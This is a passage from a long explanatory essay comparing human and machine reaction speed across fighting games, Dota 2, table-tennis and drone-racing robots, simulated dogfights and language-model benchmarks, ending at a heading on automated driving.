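Results against professionals are more mixed. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) describes programs built for duels in Blade & Soul, an online game made by the researchers' employer, NCSOFT. The researchers added an average delay of 230 ms, which they give as the average reaction time of the game's professionals. Both sides played the same type of character with the same skills. The programs won 21 of 34 games (62%) against five professionals, but only three of the seven games played live at the 2018 world championship.

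The results depended heavily on playing style. Oh and colleagues trained an aggressive program, a balanced one and a defensive one. They made the first aggressive by penalising it for long fights and for staying away from its opponent. It won 11 games and lost one, while the balanced program won five and lost seven, and the defensive one won five and lost five. All three had the same delay, so reaction time can't explain the difference.

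In interviews after the first games, the researchers learned that human players often need a short break between exchanges, which the aggressive program never gave them. The program could attack continuously without getting tired, an execution advantage that an action delay does not remove. Aggression may also be a good strategy in this game, but a person would find it hard to sustain for as long.

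Acting less often can even help a program. Oh and colleagues let their program choose a skill every tenth of a second but made it keep each decision about movement for longer. A full second, the longest period they tried, worked best. When the program chose a new movement every tenth of a second, its movement never became better than random, because each step was too short to have a noticeable effect. AlphaStar also became weaker when DeepMind doubled its action limit.

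OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program with a 200 ms reaction time, has the most impressive record. Canaan and colleagues report that it lost to professionals at the game's biggest event of 2018 but beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019. It then played the public online for four days and won 99.4% of its competitive games, although one team beat it ten times in a row.

This record is poor evidence about decisions alone, because OpenAI Five was held to human reaction time but not to most other human limits. It had full-state access and an easier way of giving orders. It could name an ability, a target and an exact position in one command, while a person needs several key presses and an imprecise mouse movement. A writer for Motherboard compared it to a team "with programmable mice and telepathy". OpenAI also restricted the choice of characters.

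Delay seems to matter least when the surroundings are predictable. Sony AI reported in 2022 that, in time trials without other cars, its racing program Gran Turismo Sophy still lapped faster than the best human drivers when its observations arrived 100, 200 or 250 ms late. The track doesn't change, so a program that knows its shape can work out where the car will be a quarter of a second later. The tests don't show how the delayed program would have handled a rival who braked unexpectedly.

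### What would make a match fair?

Canaan and colleagues list seven ways in which a contest between a person and a machine can be unequal:

- Input: whether both observe the game in the same form, such as images on a screen.
- Output: whether both have the same actions available, with the same speed and precision.
- Experience: how long each has played this game and similar ones.
- Knowledge: whether both can use what others have worked out, such as a book of chess openings.
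- Computing power, which is hard to compare between a brain and a processor.
- Psychology: whether fear, excitement and tiredness affect both.
- Common sense: whether both know, for example, that fire is dangerous and coins are worth collecting.

Action delays and camera views partly offset machines' advantages in speed and perception. Matches can be just as unequal in other ways. Each Quake III program trained on about 450,000 five-minute games, which would take a person more than four years to play without sleep. Common sense usually favours people, who can often guess what to do in a game they have never seen.

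*When Are We Done with Games?* (Justesen, Debus and Risi, 2019) proposed a simpler test that compares only the players' perception and motor output, ignoring how they learned or how they work internally. The paper concluded that machines had not yet mastered Dota 2 or StarCraft II, because the programs had beaten top professionals only in restricted versions of the games and in limited forms of competition.

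The black-box test is better suited to measuring speed and perception advantages, because it doesn't require deciding whether four years of practice or a larger computer is fair. If a program wins with human perception and motor output, its advantage must lie in its decisions. Those decisions may still depend on fast computation. The delayed Melee programs, for example, ran six or seven rounds of prediction for every choice.

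Even this narrower equality can't be exact, partly because no single delay matches human reaction time in every situation. In the tests by Woods and colleagues, people took more than twice as long to respond when they had to identify a letter first. The delays added to these programs, between 200 and 267 ms, are close to the time people need for the simplest reactions. They are probably too short for a surprise that a player has to identify before responding, such as one of many possible spells, and may be too long for an event that a player expects, since a person who guesses correctly can act at the same moment.

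A person's reaction time also varies a lot from one trial to the next, while a program with a constant delay can learn to compensate for it precisely. Firoiu and colleagues expected a variable delay to be much harder to compensate for by prediction. A program that plays from images also has an advantage in vision, because it can measure the distance between two objects to the pixel and, unlike a human eye, sees the edge of the screen as sharply as the centre.

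Canaan and colleagues argue that a completely fair opponent would have to be more or less a human who has lived a human life. Equalising the other way, by letting the person use stored tables and simulate future moves as the machine does, would lead to an absurd result in which both sides play moves chosen by the same program.

Handicaps are still useful for studying one advantage at a time. A handicapped match tests how well a machine makes decisions, but machines used outside games don't have to be handicapped. Canaan and colleagues note that acting very often and using more information than a person could process may be extremely desirable in real-world uses. A machine's performance at full speed is often more relevant for judging how dangerous it is.

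### The Grok 5 challenge

On 25 November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match that would have applied these ideas to a general-purpose AI. He wanted Grok 5, the next language model from his company xAI, to play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. According to PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports*, Grok would have to watch the monitor through a camera, with no better than normal human eyesight, and xAI would limit its reaction speed and click rate. T1, the winners of the last three world championships, replied that they were ready, and Marc Merrill, co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, offered to discuss the match.

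These conditions come close to the black-box test and are stricter than OpenAI Five's because they rule out full-state access. That restriction would matter in League of Legends. *Fakerの「7秒で20回カメラ切り替え」動画が話題に* (飯田, 2026) describes a video in which T1's star player, Faker, switches his view of the map 20 times in seven seconds, or once every 350 ms. A program with full-state access would not need to switch views.

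Musk also said that Grok 5 would be able to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting. If it did so without years of simulated practice, the two sides would also be more evenly matched in experience. But his post left out important details, including the size of the caps and whether the five players on Grok's team could share everything they saw.

The match does not seem to have taken place. xAI had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 but had still not released it on 7 December, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reported that in November Musk was still predicting that Grok 5 would overtake a rival Anthropic model within months. T1 therefore had no opponent unless xAI used an unreleased version.

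## Do fast reactions still win when machines must use real sensors and bodies?

A computer game can give a program exact data and carry out its commands immediately. A physical machine has to estimate where things are from imperfect sensors, and its motors need time to move its body. Table tennis, drone racing and air combat are good tests of whether machines keep a speed advantage under these conditions, because skilled people in all three often have less than a second to respond.

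### From cameras to racket

Sony AI built Ace, a robot arm, to play table tennis under official rules. Nine cameras around the court film the ball 200 times a second, and software combines their images to calculate its position. Three more sensors measure the ball's spin by tracking its logo, using moving mirrors to keep the ball in view. Their pixels respond only to changes in brightness, so they can capture motion that would blur in an ordinary image. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* reports a delay of 10.2 ms for this whole sensing stage.

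A neural network then moves the arm's eight joints and can change the swing while the ball is in the air. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, told Reuters that competitive shots need at least eight joints (Dunham). Three set the racket's position, two set its angle, and three provide the shot's speed and strength.

Sony AI trained the network that moves the robot's arm by trial and error in a simulation, where exact data on the ball is available. *Inside Project Ace* (Sony AI, 2026) explains that a second network, called the critic, received this data and guided the first one's learning. The first network received only readings like those from real sensors, so it did not come to depend on the exact data. It learned to combine these readings and predict the ball's path, and then worked on the real robot without further training.

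Sony AI reports that Ace has an end-to-end latency of 20.2 ms, compared with roughly 230 ms for elite players. Both figures presumably measure the time until movement starts, since a full swing takes much longer than 20 ms. A ball travelling at 20 metres per second, a typical speed for a hard shot, crosses the 2.74-metre table in about 140 ms. That is longer than Ace's delay but shorter than a person's, so Ace should be able to react to shots that are too fast for people to react to.

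### Why an elevenfold lead was not enough

In its first official matches, in April 2025, Ace won three of five against elite players, who had each played for over ten years and trained about 20 hours a week, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026). It lost both matches against professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, winning only one of seven games.

Skilled players can return fast shots because they watch the opponent's body and racket and start moving before the ball has crossed the net, and sometimes before the opponent has hit it. Ace's sensors, as Sony AI describes them, track the ball, which gives no information about a shot until the opponent hits it. The players' ability to predict shots probably cancelled much of Ace's lead in reaction time.

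A robot that reacts quickly must also play the rest of the shot well. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, said that the April 2025 version of Ace did not hit the ball as hard or with as much spin as people did. It also had trouble with opponents' strongest spin. Sony AI (2026) reported that Ace returned over 75% of balls spinning at up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 turns per second. In professional play, the ball can spin at more than 160 turns per second.

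Ace was also weaker at choosing shots than at playing them. Stone said that most of the training had gone into skill, or how to move the joints, and that tactics and strategy could still improve. The elite player Rui Takenaka found that Ace answered a serve that had complicated spin with complicated spin, but answered a simple "knuckle" serve with a simpler ball that was easy to attack. Dürr told Reuters that professionals are very good at finding such weaknesses.

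Even so, Ace's fast perception clearly helped it react to balls that bounced off the net, which are rare, hard to simulate and hard for people to predict. Ace also scored more points directly from its serve than the elite players did, 16 to their eight, but serving doesn't depend on reaction time because the server decides when to start.

### Beating professionals a year later

In December 2025 Ace beat two elite players and one of two professionals. In March 2026 it played three more professionals and beat each at least once. These three were among eight professionals it faced between February and April, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), and it beat seven of the eight at least once. They included Miyuu Kihara, then ranked 26th in women's singles, and Miu Hirano, who had once been ranked fifth. Some of the earlier matches had no outside umpires, but those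 against Kihara and Hirano did.

Faster reactions explain little of this progress. The delay in detecting the ball fell from about 10 ms to 8.5 ms, which would cut the total delay by only about 7% if nothing else changed. Sony AI also doubled the size of the network that moves the arm, gave it data from matches against stronger players, and found serves that worked even when the toss varied. Engineers fitted stronger motors and removed more than 4 kg from the base.

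Sony AI also had to teach Ace to anticipate, because its arm is slower than its cameras. Ace reacts in 20 ms, but as opponents hit the ball faster, the arm had too little time to reach it, so the researchers rewarded the network for getting into position early. Hirano noticed the effect and said that wherever she aimed, "it felt like it was already waiting there."

The results also suggest that Ace struggled more with hard shots than with quick exchanges. Hirano thought it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because men with more power or better serves could break through its defence. She said it made no mistakes at all in a steady rally, which is an execution advantage. Ace won all its matches against Hirano and Kihara, but against three men who had never ranked higher than 99th in the world, it won only half, one-third and none of its matches, respectively.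 Sony AI found that Ace now hit the ball about as fast as the professionals but could not produce their highest spin.

Ace may also have benefited from being unfamiliar. All eight professionals were playing it for the first time, and Hirano said she couldn't use her usual mind games against an opponent with no emotions. AlphaStar probably had the same benefit when it first played MaNa.

### How much did the cameras matter?

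Ace's cameras make the comparison with people much less fair. John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, told the Associated Press that Sony had used "sledgehammer techniques" (O'Brien, 2026, *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*). He thought the all-seeing cameras left a person with two eyes little chance. Michael Spranger, Sony AI's president, replied in effect that the team had kept the robot's speed and reach comparable to an athlete's so that it had to win by playing well, but those limits did not apply to its cameras.

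Twelve sensors around the court give Ace close to full-state access for the ball, although their measurements contain errors and arrive late. Ace therefore shows that a fast robot can play at professional level in a room prepared for it, but not that it can do so with sensors on its own body. Other table tennis robots also depend on such rooms. Those at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 had no cameras of their own and relied on ten around the table, as Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) describes.

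This matters for judging danger because a factory's builders can install cameras wherever they like, but an automated car or a robot in an unfamiliar building has to carry its own sensors.

### Racing with one camera

Drone racing does without external cameras. Human pilots steer a drone through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. A machine flying with the same kind of camera gets roughly the same view, but it usually also has an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation, which pilots on the ground cannot feel.

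Swift, from the University of Zurich, was the first machine to win such races against champions. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) report in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* that it won 15 of 25 head-to-head races against three champions. Swift responded in about 40 ms, compared with an average of 220 ms for expert pilots, but its camera took 30 images a second while the pilots' cameras took 120. As in table tennis, reacting much faster gave the machine only a moderate advantage in results.

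Swift's developers collected training data with a motion-capture system on the track where it flew. The organisers of a championship in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 prevented this. They supplied identical drones, each with one camera and an IMU, chose the hall and the track, and did not let teams measure the track precisely.

A team from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) won with the system described in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026). One neural network marks the pixels that belong to a gate. The software calculates the drone's position from how the gate looks in the image, using the gates' known sizes and rough locations. Between images, it updates this estimate using the IMU and a model of how the drone flies. A second, very small network turns the estimate into motor commands 500 times a second, or once every 2 ms.

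All of these steps can go wrong. Hard turns exceeded the range of the accelerometers, and interference spoiled some of the images. Because the camera sat on a flexible mount, crashes often changed its angle slightly. To correct for this, the team flew a cautious lap and then adjusted the camera angle used by the software until the gates in the images matched their predicted positions.

TU Delft's drone beat three human champions in a knockout tournament. It finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, while the fastest time listed for any other competitor was 19.14 seconds. The results list no times for the final, but a team member said the drone crossed the line first, according to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025). The agency had developed the drone's control method for spacecraft.

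Finishing mattered more than speed for most of the other competitors. In five of the knockout races, the loser has no recorded time, which probably means a crash or a failure to finish. In two of those, a person beat another team's AI drone. TU Delft's drone reached 100 km/h on the track, whereas *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports a top speed of 43.2 km/h in the main time trial for another team, which reached the podium in several events. All the teams had the same drones, so the difference in speed must have come mainly from software.

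### The mistake that decided the 2026 final

In January 2026 a human pilot, the South Korean world champion Minchan Kim, beat a drone from TII Racing, an Abu Dhabi research team, in a final of up to nine races. The rules again allowed the drone only one camera and an IMU. TII's drone had flown the fastest lap of any machine at the event, 12.032 seconds, according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026).

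Kim didn't try to match this speed at first. According to Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, he often let the machine take an early lead and flew clean laps until it crashed. After eight races, the score was 4–4. In the ninth, Kim pushed harder from the start, and TII's drone clipped a gate and could not recover. The two reports seem to disagree about whether Kim or the drone was ahead at the time.

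Neither report gives a cause for that mistake. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team, said that unfamiliar lighting could affect the camera and that another drone flying close by could disturb the sensors until the machine lost control. Reacting sooner can't solve problems like these. A drone at 100 km/h covers 28 metres in a second, and the gates in the 2025 race had openings 1.5 metres wide. If the software's estimate of the drone's position is wrong by more than half that width, the drone will fly into the frame, however quickly the software sends commands to the motors.

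Al Shehhi thought the main difference was that Kim could recover from a mistake while her drone could not. This is probably because a collision moves the gates out of the camera's view just as the drone's motion becomes hard to predict, so the software loses track of where the drone is. A human pilot who sees a piece of floor and a wall can often work out which way is up and where to go next.

Machines usually make fewer mistakes than people in games, but here Kim made fewer costly ones, even though turbulence from the other drone troubled him and he said he was so nervous that he could hardly breathe. The result shows that the faster competitor can make more mistakes than its opponent when it has to rely on its own camera. It doesn't show that people are better racers overall, because the final was close and one fewer crash would have changed the result.

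### Air combat

The clearest victory for a machine in these three contests came in a simulator. In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger 5–0.

The simulator gave the program the exact position, speed and direction of Banger's aircraft. Banger had to find and follow his opponent through a virtual-reality headset, and he couldn't feel the forces that normally help a pilot judge a turn. The rules allowed only guns. An aircraft took damage while it was 500 to 3,000 feet from its opponent and inside a two-degree-wide cone extending from the opponent's nose. At 3,000 feet, the cone is only about 105 feet across.

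Heron's program did especially well in head-on passes. Two aircraft approaching each other at 200 metres per second each are within firing range for about 1.9 seconds. A pilot needs much of that time to see how the target is moving and correct the aim. The program had exact data and could correct its aim continuously, which gave it advantages in perception, speed and execution.

Air Force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because the aircraft could collide. The program was allowed to use them because the fights were simulated. Banger changed his tactics for the last fight and survived longer, but still lost. The result is strong evidence that a program with exact data can aim better than a person, but much weaker evidence that it would win a real fight.

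DARPA and the US Air Force then moved similar programs to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that experimental software could fly it. The programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart.

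The X-62A programs had to follow the safety rules that pilots follow in training, including minimum distances and altitudes, so they could no longer win by ignoring the risk of a collision. Pilots on board could take over at any time, though DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights. Real aircraft also respond less predictably than simulated ones. Over 21 flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software critical to safe flight.

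These flights tested real flying more than real sensing. The X-62A had no combat radar at the time and apparently received its opponent's position over a data link, so it still had nearly full-state access. DARPA did not announce who won. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A in May 2024 and described its fights with an experienced pilot as roughly even. His account is vague and he supported the programme, but it suggests a much closer contest than the earlier 5–0 result.

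In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab let a program from the company Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter in simulated long-range combat, once against another real Gripen. Reaction time matters much less at such distances, because two aircraft that are 50 kilometres apart and closing at 500 metres per second have 100 seconds before they meet. To win, a program has to choose a better course or a better moment to fire, or make better sense of uncertain radar contacts.

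### What carries over from simulation

| Contest | What the machine observed | Result for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Exact data from the simulator | Won 5–0 |
| Ace, February–April 2026 | 12 sensors around the court | Beat 7 of 8 professionals at least once |
| Swift, 2022 | Cameras and IMU on the drone | Won 15 of 25 races |
| Abu Dhabi, April 2025 | One camera and IMU on the drone | Won the tournament |
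| Abu Dhabi, January 2026 | One camera and IMU on the drone | Lost 5–4 |

The machines with the most complete information have the most one-sided results. This is only suggestive, because the contests also differ in their rules, their opponents and how long engineers had worked on each machine. TU Delft's results give better evidence, because the team flew the same networks in simulation and on the real track.

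Bahnam and colleagues trained six networks to fly a drone through a track, from a cautious one that needed about 23 seconds to an aggressive one that needed about 16. Their times in real flights closely matched their average times in simulation, but their crash rates did not. All six networks succeeded in about 90% of simulated flights, while in real flights the faster ones were less reliable. The researchers explain that the simulator did not accurately reproduce errors in estimating the drone's position from its camera, and that these errors sometimes caused real crashes.

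Small errors in simulated physics can also make a machine fail in the real world. TU Delft's earlier networks learned to copy mathematically ideal flights. They flew perfectly in simulation but crashed real drones. Improving the simulated physics never fixed this, so the team trained networks by trial and error on many simulated drones with different weights, motors and aerodynamics. These networks could fly a real drone that didn't exactly match any of the simulated ones. Sony AI found a similar error only when stronger opponents hit harder. Its simulation overestimated air resistance at high speed, so some of Ace's smashes landed on the simulated table but flew past the end of the real one.

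Fast reactions still help in the physical world, but less than in games. A machine gains most from them when it has accurate information and a body quick enough to use it, as Ace does on its own court. When a drone relies on a single camera while moving, errors in perception can outweigh the benefit of quick reactions.

But these limits are changing quickly. Bahnam and colleagues list top speeds for autonomous racing drones that rose from 0.6 metres per second at the first race in 2016 to 9.2 in 2019, about 22 for Swift and 28 in Abu Dhabi. In about a year, Ace went from losing to professionals to beating most of those it played, and Sony AI says this came mostly from retraining the robot rather than redesigning it.

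## Are large language models fast or slow?

TU Delft's racing drone could command its motors every 2 ms because the network that flew it was very small. Large language models take much longer to act, although they write far faster than any person. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang et al., 2026) describes a game of Gomoku, or five in a row, in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had ten seconds for each move. On its first move, the model ran out of time because it spent 12.5 seconds writing 1,501 tokens (words or pieces of words), repeatedly rechecking coordinates. It was writing about 120 tokens a second, or roughly 90 English words, compared with two words a second for an advanced typist.

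### Why one action takes seconds

A language model writes one token at a time. Each token needs a complete calculation through the network, called a forward pass, and the next token depends on the result, so the model can't write the parts of an answer side by side. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, estimate the time for a response as

response time = number of tokens written × time per token

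They leave out the time to read the input, because a model processes its input all at once, which takes little time compared with writing a long answer.

Most leading models reason in writing before they answer, so they may write hundreds or thousands of tokens to choose a single click. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software, also has to wait for the result whenever it calls a tool such as a web search before it resumes writing. The time per token depends partly on the computers that run the model. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) announced faster performance from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already in use.

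Decision models avoid most of the delay by not generating text. One example is Jev, from TypeSafe AI. As *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) explains, Jev receives a description of a situation and answers questions about it by choosing from a set of options or giving a score. It needs only one forward pass.

In *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna took a median of 1,276 ms when it wrote out its answers, which averaged 40 tokens. The same network, which OpenAI also offers as a decision model, took 140 ms in that form. The decision model was only slightly less accurate on separate questions, at 68.6% instead of 71.2%, but its success rate on long tasks was 16.9% instead of 22.9%. The same network can therefore be much slower or much faster than a person, who needs about 550 ms to identify a letter and press the right button.

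Chen and colleagues found that Jev was slightly more accurate than Luna when they turned off Luna's written reasoning. *SO-Arena* (2026) found that the best open decision models trailed Luna by about ten points, probably because Luna was allowed to reason. Those models answered within 0.3 seconds, tens of times faster than Luna.

### Slowing the game down

Researchers have often added delays to game-playing programs to make matches fairer, but language models need the game slowed down instead. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *GYM-ANYTHING-RT*, built 100 small visual games that can either keep moving while the model decides (a *live clock*) or stop until it acts (a *paused clock*). Each game can also run at a fraction of its normal speed. In one, the player has to enter a code on a rotating on-screen keyboard, so a key may have moved by the time the click arrives.

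OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 9% of the games when they ran live and 75% when they were paused. Aggarwal and Welleck note that agents often need more than ten seconds to choose an action, so the table also shows how far a game advances while an agent thinks for ten seconds.

| Game speed | Game time lost in ten seconds | Games Astra solved |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 s | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 2.5 s | 17% |
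| 16 times slower | 0.63 s | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 0.16 s | 57% |
| Paused | None | 75% |

When the games ran 16 times slower, Astra's delay would have been close to a person's reaction time in the letter test. Its pass rate at that speed was also close to that of one of the researchers, who tried 20 of the games at normal speed without having seen them before and solved nine. With so few games, the researcher's true rate could be from about 26% to 66%. Still, the result suggests that Astra decided about as well as an ordinary player and failed in real time mainly because it responded too late.

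More reasoning barely helped Astra when the games ran at normal speed. It solved 8% of them at a low reasoning setting and 9% at the highest. When the games ran 64 times slower, the same change raised the share it solved from 42% to 57%. Longer reasoning probably improved its choices at normal speed too, but the extra delay cancelled the benefit.

Pausing the games also improved Astra's view of them. A paused game returned three to six images covering the most recent moments, while a live game returned a single screenshot, which doesn't show the direction of movement. Some of the rise from 57% to 75% may therefore come from better perception. Speed was not the main obstacle for weaker models. The open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 1% of the live games and 2% of versions that did not require quick action.

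Aggarwal and Welleck also removed shortcuts that would have let a player avoid acting in real time, so the 9% is weak evidence about ordinary office software, which usually waits for its user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, which wait for the player, and used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

### Actions that arrive too late

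A weaker model can win if it answers sooner. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol on 60 of the 180 tasks in RealtimeBench, which covers six types of game. A score of 100 means reaching a fixed target, such as eating 85 pieces of food in Snake. GPT-6.1-sol took an average of 18.97 seconds per response, and Jev took 0.52.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
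|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.20 | 6.20 | 29.31 | 21.78 |
| Snake | 42.71 | 0.12 | 39.65 | 14.98 |
| Tetris | 57.08 | 0.00 | 26.65 | 17.73 |
| Temple (dodging obstacles) | 43.91 | 0.63 | 25.70 | 10.86 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.00 | 0.10 | 41.59 | 8.63 |
| Bird (flying through gaps) | 33.20 | 2.00 | 6.93 | 7.07 |
| Average | 43.85 | 1.51 | 28.31 | 13.51 |

GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when the games paused, but it lost almost all of its score when they kept running. The snake moves 1.5 times a second, so it made about 21 moves during the model's median response time of 14 seconds. A live score of 0.12 corresponds to one piece of food in ten games.

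Like the delayed Melee programs, a slow language model chooses actions for a situation that may have changed by the time they take effect. Pan and colleagues call the time from observing the game to the action taking effect the *action age*. In one game of Snake, the model chose to turn left, which was safe on the board it had observed. But its answer took 824 ms and the snake moved every 667 ms, so the snake moved down a square before turning and ran into a deadly piece of decoy food.

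The Melee programs coped with a delay of 200 ms by predicting what would change. Such prediction is much harder for a language model because its delay is longer and varies with how much it writes. In Snake, one in 20 of GPT-6.1-sol's responses took about 35 seconds or more.

But a quick answer is not enough either. Of the 13 models that Pan and colleagues tested live, the best averaged only 16.62 and took 0.82 seconds per response, longer than Jev. Another model answered in 0.40 seconds but scored 4.42. All of them received the state of the game as text, so the scores don't include any mistakes they would have made reading a screen.

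Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, found a way to separate the effect of late decisions from the effect of bad ones. They trained a tiny network, much smaller than a language model, to imitate a hand-written script in a shooting game. They then compared the accuracy of the script, the same script forced to wait as long as the network did, and the network itself. The drop in accuracy from the original script to the delayed one measures the effect of lateness, and the drop from the delayed script to the network measures the effect of worse decisions.

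On a Windows computer, lateness lowered performance by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points, and worse decisions lowered it by 6.3 to 8.6. On a Linux computer that almost never skipped a step of the game, lateness no longer lowered performance, but worse decisions still lowered it by 5.6 points. A faster computer can fix lateness, but improving the decisions requires better training.

### Code in place of reflexes

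A slow model can also act quickly by writing a program that acts for it. Aggarwal and Welleck did not let models run code in their main tests, but when they allowed it, Astra's live pass rate rose from 9% to 31%. For the rotating keyboard, Astra wrote a script that found each key by comparing the screen with stored images, then clicked it within 200 ms. For a game with moving gears, it wrote one that tracked a marker on each gear, estimated its speed and released a clutch when the marker was due to reach the right angle. Astra still needed seconds to write or change a script, but once the script was running, it could act without waiting for Astra's next response.

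Having a program choose the moves works only if the model can work out in advance what the program should do and the program can reliably extract what it needs from the image. In a game about tilting a board to roll a ball, Astra's script found the ball, estimated its speed and steered it along a planned path, but the attempt failed. Wen and colleagues had mixed results with an older model, DeepSeek R1. Code helped R1 cross a busy road in one game, but R1 did better choosing its own moves in Snake and in a cooking game where it had to infer what its partner was doing.

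Better models seem to gain more from writing code. GPT-6 Luna improved only from 1% to 5%, and Astra with little reasoning improved from 8% to 14%. If this pattern holds, further progress in programming will make language models better at fast tasks even if their own responses stay slow. Agents in real use can often run code, so Astra's 31% with code is probably a better guide to what such an agent could do than its 9% without. That is still far below the 75% it scored when the games waited.

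### Slow teachers and fast players

Pan and colleagues used a slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, to prepare a fast one, Jev. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried other actions from saved positions with the clock paused, and wrote short rules for Jev to follow. Jev then tried the draft rules at full speed. They adopted a set of rules only if it raised Jev's score on separate tasks. Under one rule for Snake, Jev had to check the turn after next and keep an escape route instead of chasing food into a dead end.

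After two rounds, Jev's average live score had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games and no help from GPT-6.1-sol during play. These gains depended on practice. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote rules from records of Jev's failures alone, the score after one round was 13.08, slightly worse than with no new rules, compared with 19.35 when both models also practised. The whole process cost about $24 in fees. However, the method requires situations that researchers can save and replay, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

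Wen and colleagues instead ran a slow model and a fast one at the same time. The slow model kept planning while the fast one read its unfinished notes before each move. As the time allowed for each move shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the slow model's score when working alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05 out of 1, while the pair's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. Even the 4,000-token limit was mild by the standards of RealtimeBench, because Gemini 3.8 Flash would need about half a minute to write that many tokens at the speed it reached in Gomoku.

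Both arrangements depend on the slow model's advice being correct and up to date, and a fast model may fail to detect when it isn't. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Jev a log of events with a summary that left out the latest change. When the outdated answer was among the options, Jev chose it 61% to 100% of the time, depending on the test, even though the log contradicted it. Jev's stated confidence was almost no help in detecting these errors.

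The researchers also let Jev pass difficult questions to a stronger model. It did so for only 1.6% of a set of realistic decisions, including three of the 40 it got wrong. Its errors were mostly on questions that need several steps of reasoning. Jev's accuracy was 99% on questions that a reasoning model could answer in fewer than 250 tokens, but 50% on those that took the reasoning model more than 4,000. A fast controller could therefore act many times on a plan that no longer fits the situation before the slow model corrects it.

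### Training with a faster clock

Some of the slowness may come from training, because language models mostly learn on tasks where nothing changes while they think. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model on simple versions of Snake and Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. Each game advanced every time the model had written a set number of tokens, whether or not it had chosen an action, and the model received each new state while it was still reasoning.

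At first the model had 1,600 tokens per step. For the hardest version, the researchers cut this to 50 over 640 rounds of training, multiplying it by the same factor every 40 rounds:

factor = (50 / 1,600)^(40/640) ≈ 0.81

Each stage therefore gave the model about 19% less time than the one before.

The next test was a new task, crossing the road and returning, with 50 tokens per step. The model trained with the faster clock won 69.3% of games. It had learned to think longer in some situations than in others. A model trained in a game that paused while it thought won none, because a car always hit it while it was thinking. A third model, which had to answer within a fixed limit, was never late but made a fatal move in 76% of games and won 24.2%.

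Fifty tokens take less than a second at typical writing speeds, which is close to a human pace. But Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model in two simple games, and point out that nobody can slow down the physical world for training in the same way.

### Which speed matters?

A language model can be faster than a person at one part of a task and slower at another. Tang and colleagues gave people and agents the same 50 tasks with a live clock. In games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best agent 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. On web tasks, such as winning an auction before it closed, the agent Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people 7.3%.

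Tang and colleagues suggest that people lost time working out unfamiliar rules, which the agents could read and interpret quickly. The 27 participants were recruited online, and people who knew the websites would probably have done much better. Even so, the reversal is large enough to show that a deadline doesn't always favour whoever reacts faster.

Throughput can improve while reactions get slower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a decision model that answers a single request in 30 ms, or about 33 a second if it handles them one at a time. In batches of 64, it may make 500 decisions a second, but each batch takes 128 ms. Throughput is then about 15 times higher, while each answer takes about four times as long.

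"AI speed" therefore covers several quantities, and a figure for one can be badly misleading about another. In a contest decided within a second, the time per action matters most, and a model that reasons in writing will usually lose unless it has prepared a script or a faster model beforehand. In work that takes hours and consists mainly of reading, planning and writing, tokens per second and the number of copies running matter much more. Arguments that an AI could gain power by thinking faster than people mostly concern the second kind of work, so Astra's 9% in live games is little evidence against them.

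## Does faster reaction make automated driving safer?

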